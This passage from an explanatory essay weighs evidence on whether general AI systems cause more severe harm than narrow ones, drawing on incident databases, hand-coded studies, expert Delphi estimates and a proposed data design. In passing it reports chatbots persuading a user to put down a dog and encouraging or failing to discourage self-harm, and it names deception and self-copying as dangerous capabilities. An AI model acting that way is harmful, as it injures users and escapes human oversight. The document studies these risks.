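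Errors in the scores would affect any such comparison. According to Mylius, a language model first summarises the reports of an incident and lists the harms. In a separate step, it scores each type of harm from that list alone, because commentary in the reports had led to mistakes. His spot checks suggested errors of one or two points in about a fifth of incidents, more often for harms that are hard to count.

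If those errors were random, they would have little effect on a comparison of averages. In a group of 500 incidents, they would usually shift the average by less than 0.1 of a point. Errors in one direction would not cancel out. For example, the press might describe general systems in more alarming terms, leading the language model to score a fifth of their incidents one point too high. The average for general systems would then be 0.2 points too high, however many incidents researchers added.

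Two experts independently rated ten incidents on ten types of harm for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Their agreement was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Several language models agreed at least that well with the experts' final joint ratings, but 0.31 is a low standard to meet. The update warns that language models can bunch their ratings in a narrow part of a scale, which would hide real differences. Ten incidents are too few to reveal a bias for or against one kind of system. The team plans to run a larger study and reclassify the whole database.

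### Who gets hurt

Incident records give more information about who is harmed than about how severe the harm is. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examined 499 incidents involving systems that produce text, images, audio or video. Most of the incidents harmed people who had not used the system. The pattern was clearest for what the researchers call autonomy harms, mainly impersonation and the loss of rights over one's work or likeness. All but one of the 178 autonomy harms affected a person or organisation other than the user. When users were harmed, the most common cause was a false statement that the system had presented as fact.

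People who don't use a system cannot protect themselves by giving it up, and they may not know that it has harmed them, which could delay detection. The same is equally true of many narrow systems. People on Australian benefits, for example, did not choose to use Robodebt.

Li and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier study by Velázquez and others of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, in which the vast majority of incidents harmed the person interacting with the system. The difference may be real, but Velázquez's team used language models to classify incidents, while Li and Bickersteth coded theirs by hand. The two teams may also have disagreed about who counts as interacting with a system. For example, a defendant whom a court's software rates as high risk is directly involved but did not choose to use the software.

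Generative systems are also not necessarily general. In 218 of the 499 incidents, the system produced only images, only video or only audio, and some systems of this kind do a single job, such as making people in photos appear nude.

Whether the harm was intended may be a more important difference. Malicious use contributed to 198 of the 499 incidents (40%), often through deepfakes. In Hoffmann's sample, which covered all kinds of AI, most incidents were unintentional. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the share of incidents with an intentional cause rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Someone who wants to do harm will look for a system's most damaging use, and a general system offers more uses. Still, many deliberate harms are minor, so a larger share of deliberate incidents does not make the typical incident worse.

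Li and colleagues' data cannot show whether generative systems do more severe harm. When a report did not make clear whether anyone had suffered, they assumed the worst. For example, when a chatbot convinced its user to have their dog put down, the researchers classified the incident as though the decision had been wrong. This is a reasonable way to map risks, but it would inflate a severity score. Even so, they found only nine cases of physical harm, five of which they classed as loss of life.

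### What the records leave out

All these studies rely on databases that draw heavily on press reports, so dramatic cases are more likely to appear in them than dull ones. Mengesha and colleagues add that incidents reported in English are overrepresented. They also show how far counts can mislead. They searched two databases for cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, and made their own estimate from data on usage:

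| What they counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching incidents in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Separate harms described in those incidents | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | 5,000 to 55,000 times |
| Matching entries in the OECD's monitor | 8 | 77 | About 10 times |
| Individual cases left after removing duplicates and general stories | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations that went badly | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |

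The second row rose so steeply because two of the 2025 entries each covered a huge number of people or conversations. One was about OpenAI's estimate of how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking, and the other about chatbot characters on several platforms.

Every row in the table also lacks a figure for the amount of use, so total harm could be rising while harm per use falls. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend for cyberattacks and deepfake scams, because attackers do not disclose how often they try and failed attacks mostly go unreported.

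Uneven reporting can distort how severe harms appear, as well as how frequent. Suppose narrow and general systems each cause 1,000 small errors and 10 disasters. Journalists report every disaster, but they find chatbots more interesting than payroll software, so they report 100 of the general systems' small errors and only 10 of the narrow systems'. Disasters then make up half of the reports about narrow systems and 9% of those about general ones. The narrow systems' failures therefore look far more severe, although the two kinds of system are equally harmful.

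Slow harms often produce no distinct incident to record. Hoffmann mentions the effects of AI companions on relationships and of relying too much on AI in education, and Li and colleagues mention the gradual devaluation of human creative work. General systems plausibly do more of this kind of damage because people use them in so many parts of life. If they do, incident records understate their harm.

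Incident records also leave out catastrophes that have not happened. If general systems had a 20% chance of causing one each year, they would still have a 41% chance of going their first four years without one. At the same annual risk, the chance of going 30 years without one would be about one in 800. A record without catastrophes is therefore much more reassuring about older narrow systems than about chatbots and agents.

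### What 272 experts expect

Researchers can ask experts about harms that have no past cases to study. Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for a three-round Delphi study from September to November 2025. The experts estimated how severe the harm from 24 kinds of risk would be over the next five years. Each expert rated only risks in their own field, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

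They considered two futures. In "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new safeguards against AI risks. In the other, they take practical and cost-effective measures. The five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual were these:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe with mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
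| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

The order means little, because only 0.05 of a point separates first place from fifth. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had an estimated chance of at least 10% of causing a catastrophe. With mitigation, five were still above 10%: three of those in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment (counted as one risk). None of the 24 fell below 5%.

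Saeri and colleagues caution that the figures represent "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". They chose participants for their knowledge of AI risk, not for a record of accurate forecasts, and people who worry about AI may be more willing to take part. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than successful forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, although one of them used a threshold of 800 million deaths instead of one million.

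In the Delphi study, an event could also count as a catastrophe without killing anyone, if it caused a loss about ten times the estimated cost of NotPetya. The study described mitigation only briefly, so the experts may have pictured different measures.

Readers also can't combine the percentages into one overall probability without knowing how the risks are related. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If the same chain of events lay behind all of them, the chance could be as low as 10%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined figure, and they think the outcomes are probably correlated.

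The study rated kinds of risk and did not compare narrow systems with general ones. "Weapons and cyberattacks" could cover both a narrow tool that designs a toxin and a general agent that breaks into a network. "Dangerous capabilities" seems to fit general systems better, because it includes deception, persuasion and a system's ability to spread copies of itself. But it also includes weapons development, to which narrow tools can contribute.

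For nearly all the risks, the experts gave developers of general-purpose models a high or primary share of the responsibility. The study defined responsibility partly by who is able to act, and a developer can reduce several risks at once by adding a safeguard to a general model. The experts' answer would therefore make sense even if narrow systems were equally harmful.

The severity scale had no category for psychological harm, so it may also have missed some of what worried the experts. Overreliance on and unsafe use of AI ranked eighth among their top concerns but only twentieth by severity.

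### Data that could answer the question

To compare the severity of harm from narrow and general systems, researchers would need the following for each incident:

- **System:** the job it did, whether it was narrow or general, the model behind it and everything it had access to.
- **Exposure:** how often people used it and how many people it affected.
- **Timing:** when the first harmful action happened, when someone able to act found out and when the harm stopped.
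- **Severity:** the harm to each victim as well as the total, taken from medical, financial or court records where possible.
- **Recovery:** the share of the harm that people had undone after one year and after five, and what this cost.

The data would also have to include near misses and a random sample of systems that ran without trouble, so that it did not depend on what made the news.

Researchers could then match similar pairs, such as a narrow hiring tool and a general one, and compare the harm when they went wrong. If the general systems did worse harm, researchers could next compare only incidents that had the same breadth and took equally long to detect and stop. If the gap disappeared, generality would matter mainly through those factors, and companies could reduce the harm by limiting a system's reach or stopping it sooner. If the gap remained, that would suggest another cause,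 such as an agent's ability to access data that nobody expected it to.

Such a study would have to be large, because severe harm is rare. If 2% of incidents with narrow systems and 4% of those with general ones reached level 4, researchers would need about 1,140 incidents of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is 2,280 in all, more than the 1,600 in the MIT tracker, which are of uneven quality.

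Reporting laws are unlikely to fill the gap soon. Mengesha and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act directs reports about high-risk systems to national authorities and reports about the most powerful general-purpose models to the EU's AI Office. Nobody has to combine or publish these reports. Many high-risk systems are narrow, so the reports needed to compare narrow and general systems would be held by different offices. California's law, and New York's from 2027, apply only to a handful of leading AI developers, which leaves out most makers of narrow systems. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from companies to track harms too private or diffuse for anyone to report. A regulator could start with a single task, such as screening applicants, and require the same records from every vendor.
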